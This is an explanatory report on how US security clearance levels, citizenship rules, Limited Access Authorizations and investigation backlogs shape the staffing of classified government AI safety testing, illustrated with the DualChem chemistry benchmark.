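# Security Clearance Requirements and the Staffing of Government AI Safety Research

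## What a security clearance is and which AI safety work requires one

A security clearance is a government's finding that it can trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. The government keeps this information secret because its release would harm national security. Most research doesn't involve classified information, but some government research on AI safety does, and the people who do it need clearances first.

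AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by behaving in ways their makers did not intend. Companies, universities and non-profit groups do most of it. Governments take part mainly by testing frontier models, the most capable of their time, to find out whether they would help someone break into computer networks or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In the United States, the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department's laboratories and CAISSI, a Commerce Department testing center, are involved in this testing, some of which is secret.

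### Levels and need-to-know

US agencies grant clearances at three levels, based on the harm a leak would do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), releasing Confidential information would damage national security, releasing Secret information would cause "serious damage", and releasing Top Secret information would cause "exceptionally grave damage". The agency that owns the information chooses its level. Agencies have guidelines for this but do not always agree, so two offices that test the same AI model could classify similar results at different levels and need staff with different clearances.

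Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) concerns intelligence sources and methods, and a person needs a separate approval to see it, usually on top of a Top Secret clearance. Job advertisements write the combination as TS/SCI. Special access programs are highly sensitive projects with their own admission procedures. According to George Washington University's *Security Clearance FAQ*, the Energy Department mainly issues two clearances that other agencies do not: Q, roughly equivalent to Top Secret, and L, roughly equivalent to Secret.

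A clearance at the right level does not entitle anyone to read a particular document. *Executive Order 12968* (1995), which created one system for the whole executive branch, requires a favorable decision after a background investigation, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know". Need-to-know means that someone who already holds the information has judged that the person requires that specific information for a lawful government task. The holder must also check the person's eligibility and challenge requests that seem unfounded. A machine-learning engineer with a Top Secret clearance therefore cannot read another team's questions about chemical weapons unless someone on that team decides that the engineer needs them.

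### Why nobody can apply alone

Individuals cannot apply for a clearance on their own. An employer has to sponsor the application, and only for a job that requires classified access. The *FAQs* of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most US background investigations, say that a private company must first decide that a post on a classified contract requires access. It can then put forward an employee, or a candidate who has accepted a written job offer and will start within 30 days of receiving the clearance. The company also needs a clearance for its premises and management. People who already hold clearances cannot nominate others, as the DCSA officials who decide cases explain in DCSA's *FAQS*. For government jobs, the Congressional Research Service reports that the government will not request or pay for an investigation until it has offered the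 person a position.

The rule exists because each additional person with access is one more person who could leak information. Under the 1995 order in the Federal Register, agencies must keep the number of eligible people to the minimum their work requires. They may not seek a clearance for someone just so that person can move around a secure building without an escort.

Under this rule, an AI researcher at a university cannot get cleared this year in case the government needs them next year, and an agency generally cannot clear fifty specialists in preparation for an emergency. The clearance process begins only after the person has accepted an offer. The order allows one-time participation in a classified project, but the investigation must meet the usual standards, and access ends on a fixed date or event. In June 2026 the White House issued NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on AI in national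 security, which called for a reserve of outside AI experts whom agencies could call on when needed. Small Wars Journal (2026), a publication on military affairs, called the idea untested and listed clearance timelines among its practical challenges.

### Four decisions that people often confuse

Up to four separate decisions determine whether a researcher can work on a classified AI test. People tend to call them all "getting cleared", but different officials make them on different grounds.

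Most ordinary federal civil-service jobs are open only to US citizens and nationals, even if the work involves no secrets. This hiring rule does not apply to contractors' employees, because they are not federal employees.

Suitability concerns whether a person's character and conduct fit government service. For contractors and some categories of staff, the official term is "fitness". Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026) explain in their guide for applicants, *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, that the government vets all its employees and contractors for this, whether or not they will see anything classified. The hiring agency looks at misconduct in earlier jobs, crime, dishonesty, violence, heavy drinking and illegal drug use, among other things. Some jobs without classified access carry enough responsibility to count as "public trust" positions, which require an additional finding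 within the same process. A person who has passed a public trust check does not have a clearance, though the paperwork can feel similar.

Eligibility is the clearance decision itself. Adjudicators apply the thirteen guidelines of a directive known as SEAD 4. Several overlap with the suitability factors, but the suitability factors don't include foreign influence or foreign preference. This matters in a field as international as AI, because a citizen whose parents and former co-authors live abroad may pass a suitability check easily and first face hard questions at this stage. Non-citizens are not eligible, though in rare cases they can get narrow permission to see specified information.

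As a last step, an eligible person has to satisfy whoever runs a particular program before getting access to it. The head of the agency that created a special access program sets its access procedure. Some intelligence and law enforcement agencies also require a polygraph, a medical examination or a psychological evaluation.

A researcher can pass some of these and never face the others. A citizen who passes the suitability check can spend years on unclassified model testing without a clearance. Someone else may have eligibility but no current job that requires it. Walsh and colleagues note that the clearance may then become inactive while the eligibility remains valid for a set period. The Congressional Research Service points out that no statute defines "security clearance" and treats it as the same thing as eligibility, whereas Walsh and colleagues reserve the term for people who also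 have a sponsor, a need for access and a signed nondisclosure agreement. A count of "cleared AI researchers" could differ considerably between the two definitions.

### What makes AI safety work classified

Most of the classified work consists of evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or will do when asked. An evaluation counts as classified if its questions, methods, results or setting are secret. The secrecy usually has one of three causes.

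Testing AI models for weapons knowledge is one kind of safety work that can require a clearance. To find out whether a model can supply a dangerous piece of information, a tester has to ask for it and recognize a correct reply. A thorough set of questions on nuclear weapons design, with an answer key, would itself be a partial guide to the subject. The need for clearance is clearest in the nuclear case, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts the underlying information no matter who writes it down. This helps explain why *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, an overview by Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in federal offices, names the three nuclear weapons laboratories as possible sites for classified evaluation. Much of the relevant biology and chemistry is in textbooks and journals, so testers in those fields can do more unclassified work.

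Testing a model for dangerous capabilities can also require intelligence about adversaries. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that such a test should measure what a model adds to the tools an actor already has. The tester must therefore specify the actor and the bottleneck the model would remove. Public information is enough for an imaginary novice, but to test for a real group or a foreign weapons program, the tester needs to know what those people have tried and where they got stuck, and that knowledge often comes from spies and intercepted communications.

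The third is unpatched software. A strong model in a cyber test may find a real flaw in a product that banks or hospitals use, and until the maker fixes it, the test result could show someone how to break in. In June 2026, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, directed agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for models' cyber abilities. But agencies can't keep the flaws entirely secret, because the companies that must write the patches need to know about them.

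Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that outsiders will not be able to see the benchmark that determines which models the order covers. The usual argument for keeping a test secret is that developers can train on a public one, deliberately or by accident, after which a high score means little. But testers can prevent that by keeping the questions private without classifying them. Classification would require the staff who handle the questions to have clearances, not just be trustworthy. NSPM-11 leaves this choice partly open. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, it ordered standard testing methods for national security AI "accounting for classification levels", with publication "where appropriate".

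It is hard to tell how much government testing is classified today. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that houses CAISSI, says in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* that the center's job is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security and to coordinate with the defense, energy and intelligence agencies. Many of the outside experts come through a taskforce that includes people from the National Security Agency and the Energy Department, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that "support testing in classified environments", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Nextgov/FCW's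 *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" there, though NIST's wording shows only that such testing is possible. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but NIST did not say how many were classified.

### Work that needs no clearance

Most AI safety research does not require a clearance. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to learn how it arrives at its answers. Alignment researchers try to train models to pursue the aims their developers intend. Both groups work with models, code and published papers that the government has not classified. A company may treat its models and code as trade secrets, but it can require employees to keep them confidential without asking a government agency to investigate those employees.

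A good deal of government evaluation is public too. NIST has published assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It invited comments on a draft guide to automated testing in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and did so again in November with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the center now uses where it used to write AI. "Uplift" is the help a model gives a user beyond what that person could already do.)

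Even work on biological weapons risk is partly open. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, worked with the biosecurity group SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley on a study of novices who attempted complex biology tasks on a computer. Those with AI help consistently beat a group limited to internet search, and on several benchmarks they outscored trained experts. However, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer reveal anything about new models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk. If testers have to keep writing harder questions, some will probably come closer to material that an agency would want to classify.

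### One chemical evaluation, step by step

DualChem, a test that Scale released in October 2026, is an example of how this work is divided. It grew out of a research agreement with CAISSI and covers "dual-use" chemistry, meaning knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the test has 600 questions and that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on them. The models were right about half the time, and the best model about 67 percent of the time. Models usually answered even the questions they recognized as potentially dual-use.

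FedScoop's account does not mention clearances, so the right-hand column below is an inference from applying the access rules to this type of evaluation.

| Step | What happened in DualChem | Would it need cleared people? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the danger to test for | The government chose chemistry | Yes, if the choice rests on intelligence about real groups |
| Define the scope and types of question | CAISSI and other government experts advised Scale | Only if the advice draws on classified knowledge |
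| Write and check the questions | Experts curated them and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them | No for ordinary chemistry, yes for classified weapons details |
| Run the models and score the replies | Scale tested about 30 models | No, unless the questions or answers are secret |
| Decide what the scores mean for national security | Scale leaves this to the government | Often, because it means comparing scores with real threats |

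The government contributed mostly at the beginning. Sehwag (2026) writes in *Introducing DualChem* that CAISSI and government specialists informed the test's scope and how it sorts questions by type. Scale kept the questions private so that models could not learn them in advance, and nobody had to classify them to do this.

A classified version of the same test would need many more cleared people than the few who know the secrets. The engineer who loads the questions onto a computer and the statistician who looks into an odd score can both read classified details, so both need clearances, although neither has to know any chemistry. An agency can reduce the number by having uncleared staff build and debug the software on harmless questions, then giving it to a small cleared team for the real run. This works less well if something breaks during that run, because the person who wrote the code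 isn't allowed to look at the screen.

The hardest people to find for such a team are those who understand both frontier models and the relevant weapons or cyber problem, and many AI specialists are not US citizens. How many qualified people do the clearance rules exclude, and how long do they delay the rest? Something else may limit staffing more. Horizon reported in June 2026 that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, one of the bodies in charge of the new classified cyber benchmark, had lost about a third of its staff in a year, and faster clearances alone would not replace them.

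## Citizenship rules and how much of the field they exclude

Only US citizens can hold a US security clearance, and with few exceptions only citizens can take an ordinary federal job. This rules out many people in AI. About six in ten people who earn computing doctorates at US universities hold temporary visas. If they stay, most will need at least five more years to become citizens, and some will need more than fifteen.

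### Who may hold a clearance

The citizenship rule comes from Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, which lets agencies grant clearance eligibility "only to employees who are United States citizens". An investigation must also show "freedom from conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion", and officials must resolve any doubt in favor of national security.

Lawful permanent residents (green card holders) cannot get a security clearance. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* states that non-citizens "do not qualify for a security clearance", and ClearanceJobs (2018), a trade site for cleared workers, says the same about permanent residents. A foreign engineer at a contractor cannot start work on an interim clearance either, because the industrial security rules in the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, deny non-citizens temporary access.

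Naturalized citizens can apply on the same terms as anyone else. The 1995 order prohibits discrimination based on national origin, although relatives abroad can make the clearance decision harder. A count of foreign-born researchers therefore includes many whom the citizenship rule does not exclude.

Citizenship is a rough test of trustworthiness. Someone who has lived in California for fifteen years on visas and a green card cannot apply, while someone who naturalized last month can. The main argument for the rule is that foreign governments have power over their own nationals. They can call them home, withhold their passports or prosecute them for refusing to cooperate. Some of that power can remain after naturalization, especially over people with family in their country of origin. The government weighs that risk case by case for naturalized citizens, but usually does not consider non-citizens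 individually.

### Who may take a federal job

The restriction on jobs is older than the one on clearances. President Ford's *Executive Order 11935* (1976) barred agencies from giving competitive-service jobs to anyone who was not "a citizen or national of the United States". Competitive-service jobs are those that agencies fill through open civil-service competition. Non-citizen nationals come mostly from American Samoa. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, can make exceptions in specific cases or for temporary appointments.

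Ford's order does not cover the excepted service, the jobs that agencies fill outside the usual competition, but Congress also restricts those jobs by limiting whom agencies can pay. The 2026 spending bill published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) barred agencies from using federal money to pay employees stationed in the continental United States unless they were citizens, others who owe allegiance to the United States, permanent residents seeking citizenship, or refugees and people with asylum who had declared that they intended to become citizens. Congress passed the bill in February 2026 as part of the package that Compliance Alliance's *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026) summarizes. A new PhD on a student or work visa is in none of these groups, so an agency would generally have no lawful way to pay their salary. A green card holder seeking citizenship could draw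 a federal salary but still not get a clearance.

The government's AI testing center belongs to the Commerce Department, which has its own procedure for the rare exceptions. The department's *HR Bulletin FY07 071* (2023), which appears from its number to date from fiscal year 2007, requires a manager who wants to hire a non-citizen to document the recruitment effort, list the other applicants and justify rejecting each of them. Someone hired this way because no qualified citizen was available cannot normally move or be promoted into a competitive-service job, and cannot supervise staff or make policy. These limits and the approval process would give a manager who needs to fill a vacancy quickly little reason to try. The request goes to the department's head of human resources, then to its security office for a risk assessment, and finally to OPM.

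These hiring rules do not bind contractors, so a company working for the government can employ a Chinese or German engineer on unclassified model testing. Such an engineer could do much of the work on a benchmark like DualChem. Once the work becomes classified, the company has to keep non-citizens away from it. Under the eCFR, contractors must "make every effort" to ensure that non-citizens do not have duties that may require classified access.

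### The Limited Access Authorization

The one narrow exception to the clearance rule is the Limited Access Authorization (LAA), which lets a non-citizen see specified classified information for a single program or project. DCSA cancels the LAA when the project ends. If the holder sees anything outside its scope, DCSA treats that as a compromise of classified information.

Only the employer can apply for an LAA, and a senior official at the agency that placed the contract must approve it. Under the eCFR rules, the person must have "unique or unusual skills or expertise" that a specific contract urgently needs, and the employer must be unable to readily find "a cleared or clearable U.S. citizen". The second condition is hard to meet because "clearable" covers every citizen who could probably get a clearance, as well as those who already have one. A firm that wanted a Brazilian specialist in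 model evaluation would have to explain why it could not readily find an American to put through the normal clearance process.

To apply for an LAA, the employer first gets either a written decision that the government may disclose the information to the person or an export license approved by the State Department. It then sends DCSA a form endorsed by the official responsible for the contract, along with proof of the person's citizenship and any foreign clearance certificate. DCSA also requires an approved plan for controlling the technology. The researcher fills in the standard security questionnaire only after DCSA accepts the application. The government then conducts a Tier 5 investigation, the kind it uses for Top Secret clearances, even though an LAA never gives access above Secret. An LAA is therefore likely to take longer than a citizen's Secret clearance and to give access to less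 information.

Under the 1995 order, a person with a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) may see only classified information that the United States would release to that person's current country of citizenship. Investigators must also be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. An Australian who has worked in Seattle for a decade might easily meet both conditions. A Chinese citizen with the same career would probably fail the first condition, even with a green card, because the government would release very little classified material about weapons or cyber attacks to China.

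The eCFR also lists information that an LAA can never cover. The list includes most of what makes AI testing secret, as the table shows for the main kinds of classified evaluation.

| Classified AI test | Could an LAA cover it? |
|---|---|
| Questions on nuclear weapons design | No, because the rules exclude nuclear weapons data |
| A test that models a real terrorist group or foreign weapons program | No, if it uses intelligence information |
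| Any test classified Top Secret | No |
| A cyber test that may find unpatched software flaws | Possibly, if the material is Secret or lower, releasable to the person's country and free of communications security information |
| Chemistry or biology questions classified for their technical content | Possibly, on the same conditions |

LAAs also exclude information from other governments, although DCSA allows access if the supplying government consents in writing. This restriction could matter for joint tests with Britain. NATO information is also excluded, except for citizens of NATO countries who have a NATO clearance certificate and are working on a NATO contract.

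Agencies have somewhat more flexibility with their own employees than contractors do. The 1995 order lets the agency head, or the senior official in charge of personnel security, make exceptions to the nationality and ten-year conditions in order to "further substantial national security interests". In principle an agency head could use this for one indispensable foreign expert, but it is poorly suited to staffing a whole testing program.

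DCSA's guidance does not give the number of LAAs in force, and public figures are hard to find. The conditions suggest that the number is small and very few are likely to involve AI evaluation.

### How many people the rules exclude

The most reliable figures are for new doctorates. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency, surveys the people who earn research doctorates at US universities each year. Its *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* reports that temporary visa holders earned 61 percent of doctorates in computer and information sciences in the 2024 academic year, and 38 percent across all of science and engineering. *The United States Should Retain International Graduates to Meet Demand* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, gives 58 percent for computing in the same year. The two computing figures agree if ITIF's total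 includes graduates who did not report their citizenship.

The share of non-citizens is higher than 61 percent, because NCSES counts permanent residents together with citizens. That combined group earned 1,103 computing doctorates in 2024, so US universities produce at most about that many new computing PhDs a year who could apply for a clearance at graduation. That total covers all of computing, and NCSES does not report AI separately.

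Students now in training are unlikely to change the excluded share of the field soon. In its 2025 survey of university departments in the United States and Canada, the Computing Research Association (CRA) counted 9,714 nonresident doctoral students in computer science, 4,930 residents, and 2,345 whose status was unknown. Nonresidents were two-thirds of the students with a known status, and 70 percent of those who had just started. Most of the new students will not graduate until around 2030.

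Not all foreign graduates stay in the United States. *New Data Show U.S. Retains Significant Share of Foreign Science and Engineering* (Jauregui-Volpe) reports that NCSES followed 44,450 temporary visa holders who earned science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019, and that 32,650 of them, or 73 percent, still lived in the country in 2023.

These numbers suggest that the citizenship rule excludes around half of the recent US-trained computing PhDs who live in the country. Of every 100 new computing PhDs, 61 hold temporary visas. If 73 percent of those visa holders stay, about 45 will still be in the country some five years later. Even if all 39 citizens and permanent residents also stay, slightly more than half of the people who remain will have come on visas, and few of them will have become citizens by then. The estimate is rough because it applies a stay rate for all sciences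 to computing, where the rate may differ.

The government has to compete with other employers for the half of the pool that remains, though that half might still be plenty for a team of a few dozen. Among US computing PhDs whose jobs the CRA knew, about 61 percent went to industry. If citizens follow the same pattern, a little over 400 a year are left for universities, government and all other employers, across all branches of computing. Agencies can also recruit people who already work in industry, though those recruits would usually have to accept a pay cut.

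Figures about star researchers and company founders are more striking but less relevant to clearances. Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, cites an estimate that about 72 percent of elite AI researchers took their first degree outside the United States. Kraus does not give the sample or date behind the estimate, or say whether it covers only people who now live in the United States. Where someone went to college is a poor guide to citizenship, since an American who studied in Toronto would count as foreign and a Chinese citizen who studied at MIT would count as American.

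The figure for founders comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that looked at the US companies on *Forbes* magazine's "AI 50" list of promising startups. Kraus reports that 60 percent of the companies on the latest list, as of November 2025, had at least one immigrant co-founder, and that the 2019 and 2023 lists were similar. A company counts even if only one of its four founders is an immigrant, and that person may have become a citizen decades ago.

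An older study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Hu covered in the South China Morning Post, comes closer to describing the workforce. It found that 59 percent of computer scientists with PhDs working in the United States came from abroad. That figure again includes naturalized citizens. The gap between "foreign-born" and "non-citizen" is probably wide among senior researchers, many of whom have had twenty years to naturalize, and narrow among recent graduates.

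### What this says about AI safety researchers

None of these studies counted AI safety researchers. The closest is a report by the Institute for Law & AI on how the government could bring in outside specialists during an AI emergency. The institute interviewed people in government, companies, universities and non-profits, and concluded that requiring citizenship for clearances excludes a "significant portion" of the AI experts in the country. The report's summary does not give a figure.

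An adequate count would record the citizenship, rather than the birthplace, of people on company safety teams, in research fellowships and at non-profit laboratories, and would separate US residents from people living abroad. Without such a count, applying the figure for computing PhDs to AI safety is a guess, especially as many safety researchers have no doctorate. The figure could overstate the share of non-citizens, because some of the people who test models for weapons risks come from biodefense or military cyber work, where citizens are more common. It could also be too low, because safety groups recruit internationally. But the field is young, so the figures for recent graduates are probably a better guide than those for all computer scientists.

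According to the institute, companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, while the government's own teams are small. The clearance rule therefore matters most when an agency tries to borrow or hire people from outside. A company might offer its best evaluator for a classified test and find that the rule bars that person from taking part.

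### From student visa to citizenship

Foreign researchers can meet the citizenship rule by becoming citizens, but it takes a long time. A typical route starts with five or six years on a student visa. Science and engineering graduates can then work for up to three years on the same visa, and most use that time to look for an employer to sponsor them for an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers. Employers register hundreds of thousands of candidates a year for 85,000 new H-1B visas, according to Kraus, although universities and some other employers are exempt from the cap. None of these years counts toward citizenship.

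Immigrants normally have to wait five years after getting a green card before naturalizing, or three if married to a citizen. For many researchers the wait for the green card itself is longer, because Congress limits how many people born in any one country can receive one each year. The limit is the same for large countries as for small ones. Kraus points out that because of these limits, an Indian or Chinese buyer of the Trump administration's proposed million-dollar "Gold Card" might still wait years for permanent residence. India and China supplied almost half of 2023's foreign doctoral graduates across all fields, according to NCSES's *Nearly Half of 2023 U.S. Doctorate Recipients with Temporary Visas* (2025).

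Most researchers apply under EB-1, which is for people with outstanding records in their field, or EB-2, which is mainly for people with advanced degrees. The table shows roughly how long people who reached the front of each queue in October 2025 had waited. The last column adds the five years of permanent residence.

| Country of birth | EB-1 queue | EB-2 queue | From joining the queue to citizenship |
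|---|---|---|---|
| Most countries | None | 2 years | 5 to 7 years |
| China | 3 years | 4½ years | 8 to 9½ years |
| India | 3½ years | 12½ years | 8½ to 17½ years |

On these figures, an Indian-born engineer who finished a doctorate at 28 and joined the EB-2 queue at once would become a citizen at about 45, and a French-born classmate at about 35. The real ages would be somewhat higher, because the table leaves out the months it takes to process each application. The queues also move every month, and someone who joins the Indian queue today could wait longer than the people now leaving it did. But a researcher with a strong publication record may qualify for EB-1, and some apply before they graduate. The researchers a testing center most wants to hire may therefore wait less than average.

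Green card queues depend on birthplace and LAAs depend on current citizenship, so the same person can be poorly placed for one and well placed for the other. A researcher from Mumbai who became a Canadian citizen before moving to Boston still waits in the Indian queue for a green card. An LAA, however, would limit that researcher to information the United States would release to Canada, which is much more than it would release to many other countries.

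Newly naturalized citizens still need an employer to sponsor them for a clearance, as everyone does. They then have to account for their past to investigators, who may find it hard to check any years spent abroad.

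## The background investigation: stages, backlog and waiting times

US citizens with a sponsoring employer still face a long wait. In summer 2026, employees of defense contractors waited an average of 243 days, about eight months, for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a first Secret clearance. DCSA presented these figures to contractors at a meeting, and ClearanceJobs reported them. At both levels, more than half of the wait came after the investigators had finished.

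### One application from start to finish

Suppose a defense contractor hires an American engineer to run classified cyber tests on AI models, and the clearance process begins on January 4. If every stage takes the average time for a Top Secret clearance, the engineer's file reaches the investigators on January 24. They finish on May 1, and the decision comes on September 4.

The process starts with a questionnaire called the SF-86. The engineer has to list their homes, jobs and schools from the past ten years and answer questions about relatives, foreign contacts, debts, arrests and drug use. The employer's security officer checks the form and sends it to DCSA with fingerprints. Officials at five agencies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that applicants usually take three to ten days to fill in the form. According to GAO's *Personnel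 Security Clearances* (2025), DCSA finds errors in 5 percent of applications and the US Agency for International Development found them in half. Corrections take another two to five days.

The investigating agency sends a package back if it lacks fingerprints, has blanks in the form or requests the wrong level of investigation. This happened to 2.9 percent of packages from April to June 2026, and they took an average of 12.5 days to sort out, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council is a group of senior officials in charge of reforming government vetting.

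Once DCSA accepts the package, investigators compare the engineer's answers with outside evidence. They search police, court and credit records and confirm degrees and past jobs. They also interview the engineer, and then former colleagues, neighbors and other acquaintances. They report what they found but do not recommend a decision.

Cleared Pathway's *How Long Does a Security Clearance Take*, an anonymous guide for applicants, lists jobs abroad, gaps between jobs, self-employment and employers that have closed among the things that take longer to check. Many AI researchers have at least one of these in their past, such as a job at a foreign laboratory or at a startup that no longer exists. The published waiting times do not separate these applicants from the rest, so nobody outside the government can say how much longer they wait.

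An adjudicator then reads the report and applies the thirteen guidelines of SEAD 4. If something remains unclear, the adjudicator can send the applicant written questions or ask the investigators to do more work. An agency that intends to refuse a clearance must give its reasons in writing, and the applicant can respond and appeal.

DCSA makes this decision for defense contractors' employees. It makes 85 percent of all national security clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). DCSA also conducts about 95 percent of federal background investigations, but GAO notes that most agencies decide their own employees' cases. If the engineer had joined the Commerce Department instead, DCSA would probably have done the investigation and the department would have decided the case. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency can investigate their own applicants.

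The official count of days ends when the decision enters a government database. An engineer who needs intelligence material must then be nominated separately for access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). In March 2026 a contractors' representative complained about inefficiencies in that step, according to the record of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where contractors and officials discuss industrial security.

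### Why the published waiting times differ

The government also publishes average waiting times for the whole executive branch, which are much lower than the contractor figures. In the newest official report, covering April to June 2026, the Performance Accountability Council projected an average of 146 days for Top Secret cases and 82 for Secret ones. Its targets are 75 and 40 days.

| What the figure covers | Period | Cases counted | Top Secret | Secret |
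|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole process, defense contractors | Summer 2026 | All | 243 days | 197 days |
| Whole process, entire executive branch | April to June 2026 (projected) | Fastest 90% | 146 days | 82 days |
| Whole process, defense contractors | October to December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 227 days | 156 days |
| Whole process, entire executive branch | October to December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 205 days | 92 days |
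| DCSA investigation only | April to June 2026 | All | 82 days | 57 days |
| DCSA investigation only | April to June 2026 | Fastest 90% | 67 days | 49 days |

The contractors' 243 days and the executive branch's 146 days are not directly comparable. The executive branch figure covers civil servants and military personnel as well as contractors, and it leaves out the slowest tenth of cases.

For two decades, agencies left the slowest 10 percent of cases out of the times they reported, a practice that goes back to a law Congress passed in 2004. If nine applicants wait 60 days and a tenth waits 400, the average for the fastest 90 percent is 60 days, while the average for all ten is 94. In 2026 the government began to count every case, which makes the reported times longer even if nobody waits longer.

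The council calculated DCSA's average investigation times for April to June 2026 with and without the slowest tenth of cases, which the older figures left out. Top Secret-level investigations averaged 82 days with the slowest tenth and 67 days without it. This implies that the slowest tenth averaged about 217 days, more than three times as long as the rest, not counting adjudication. A researcher who has lived in several countries is probably more likely than most applicants to be in this group.

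A fairer comparison uses the last three months of 2025, when both series excluded the slowest 10% of cases. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives 227 days for contractors' Top Secret cases and 156 for Secret. The executive branch averages for that quarter were 205 and 92 days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). Contractors waited about three weeks longer for a Top Secret clearance and about two months longer for a Secret one. The gap between contractors and government employees was larger than these figures show, because the executive branch average includes contractors.

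Adjudication seems to account for much of the difference. According to Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide from a recruitment site for cleared workers, the executive branch's Top Secret average was 220 days for July to September 2025, with 168 days for investigation and 40 for adjudication. For contractors in summer 2026, adjudication took 126 days and investigation 97. The figures cover different people and use different counting rules, but the change is large enough to suggest that the main delay for contractors has moved from investigation to adjudication.

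One plausible reason is that DCSA sped up its investigations, so finished reports arrived faster than adjudicators could review them. If so, hiring more investigators would only lengthen the adjudicators' queue. Contractors asked DCSA for the root causes at the March NISPPAC meeting.

The latest executive branch averages should also be read with some caution. The council reports an average of 148 days for Top Secret cases in January to March 2026, down from 205 in the previous quarter. Jones points out that the council had projected the same figure in its earlier report. Either the projection was exactly right or the council has not yet replaced it with a measured result.

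No law now requires agencies to finish within a fixed time. The 2004 law called for a plan under which agencies would decide most cases within 60 days, as far as practical. According to Jones, Congress replaced that provision in December 2023 with one that specifies no number of days.

### How the backlog shrank and then grew again

DCSA's backlog, which it calls its inventory, consists of the investigations it has not yet finished. Investigators divide their time between these cases and new applications, so a growing backlog usually means longer waits a few months later.

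The backlog was 725,000 cases in April 2018, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis* (2026). That number is not fully comparable with recent ones, because until 2022 the count included repeat investigations of people who already had clearances. The backlog had fallen to about 259,000 by September 2024 and to 101,000 by the end of March 2026.

Even these figures have changed after publication. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) put the backlog at about 117,000 at the end of 2025, but the council's later reports give 109,000 for the same date. Jones found that the council had lowered the figure for every past quarter that appeared in both reports, by between 8,000 and 32,000 cases, without explaining why. These revisions probably explain why ClearanceJobs gives a higher figure for September 2024, just over 290,000.

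In its report for January to March 2026, the Performance Accountability Council expected the backlog to start falling again over the summer and end the fiscal year in September below 100,000. DCSA was aiming for about 80,000. But the backlog rose in the spring. DCSA officials told contractors that demand for first-time investigations had been high since February, and the council also cited military requests and seasonal hiring.

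The Performance Accountability Council published two different backlog figures for the same quarter, so it is unclear how much the backlog rose. Its main report gives 121,000 cases, while its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives over 152,000, up from a low of 98,000 in January.

Follow-up investigations of people who already have clearances might explain the difference. The supplement shows these cases growing from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter. If the higher total includes them and the lower one doesn't, they would account for most of the gap of about 31,000. But a footnote in the supplement limits the count to first-time cases, which ought to exclude them. The council does not explain the difference in either document.

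The two documents also give different investigation times. The main report gives 67 days for Top Secret-level cases and 49 for Secret, while the supplement gives 60 and 40, although both appear to leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The lower figures may describe the last part of the quarter. Three months earlier, the council had announced times of 57 and 44 days "by the end of the quarter", but its next report gave 90 and 51 for that quarter as a whole. The higher figures are safer for an employer planning a hire.

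The follow-up cases come from continuous vetting, a system of automated record checks on people who already have clearances. It has replaced the full reinvestigations they used to undergo every few years, which DCSA stopped offering, with a few exceptions, in June 2026. When the system finds something such as an arrest, it generates an alert. Staff then decide whether the alert is genuine and whether an investigator needs to look into it.

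The number of alerts rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in spring 2025, according to *Personnel Vetting*, a GAO director's testimony to Congress (Czyz, 2026). In February 2026, DCSA announced that it was extending Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new arrests, to more contractors' employees, which will probably produce more alerts (DCSA, 2026). Continuous vetting can reveal a problem years before the next reinvestigation would have, but following up on alerts takes investigators away from new applicants.

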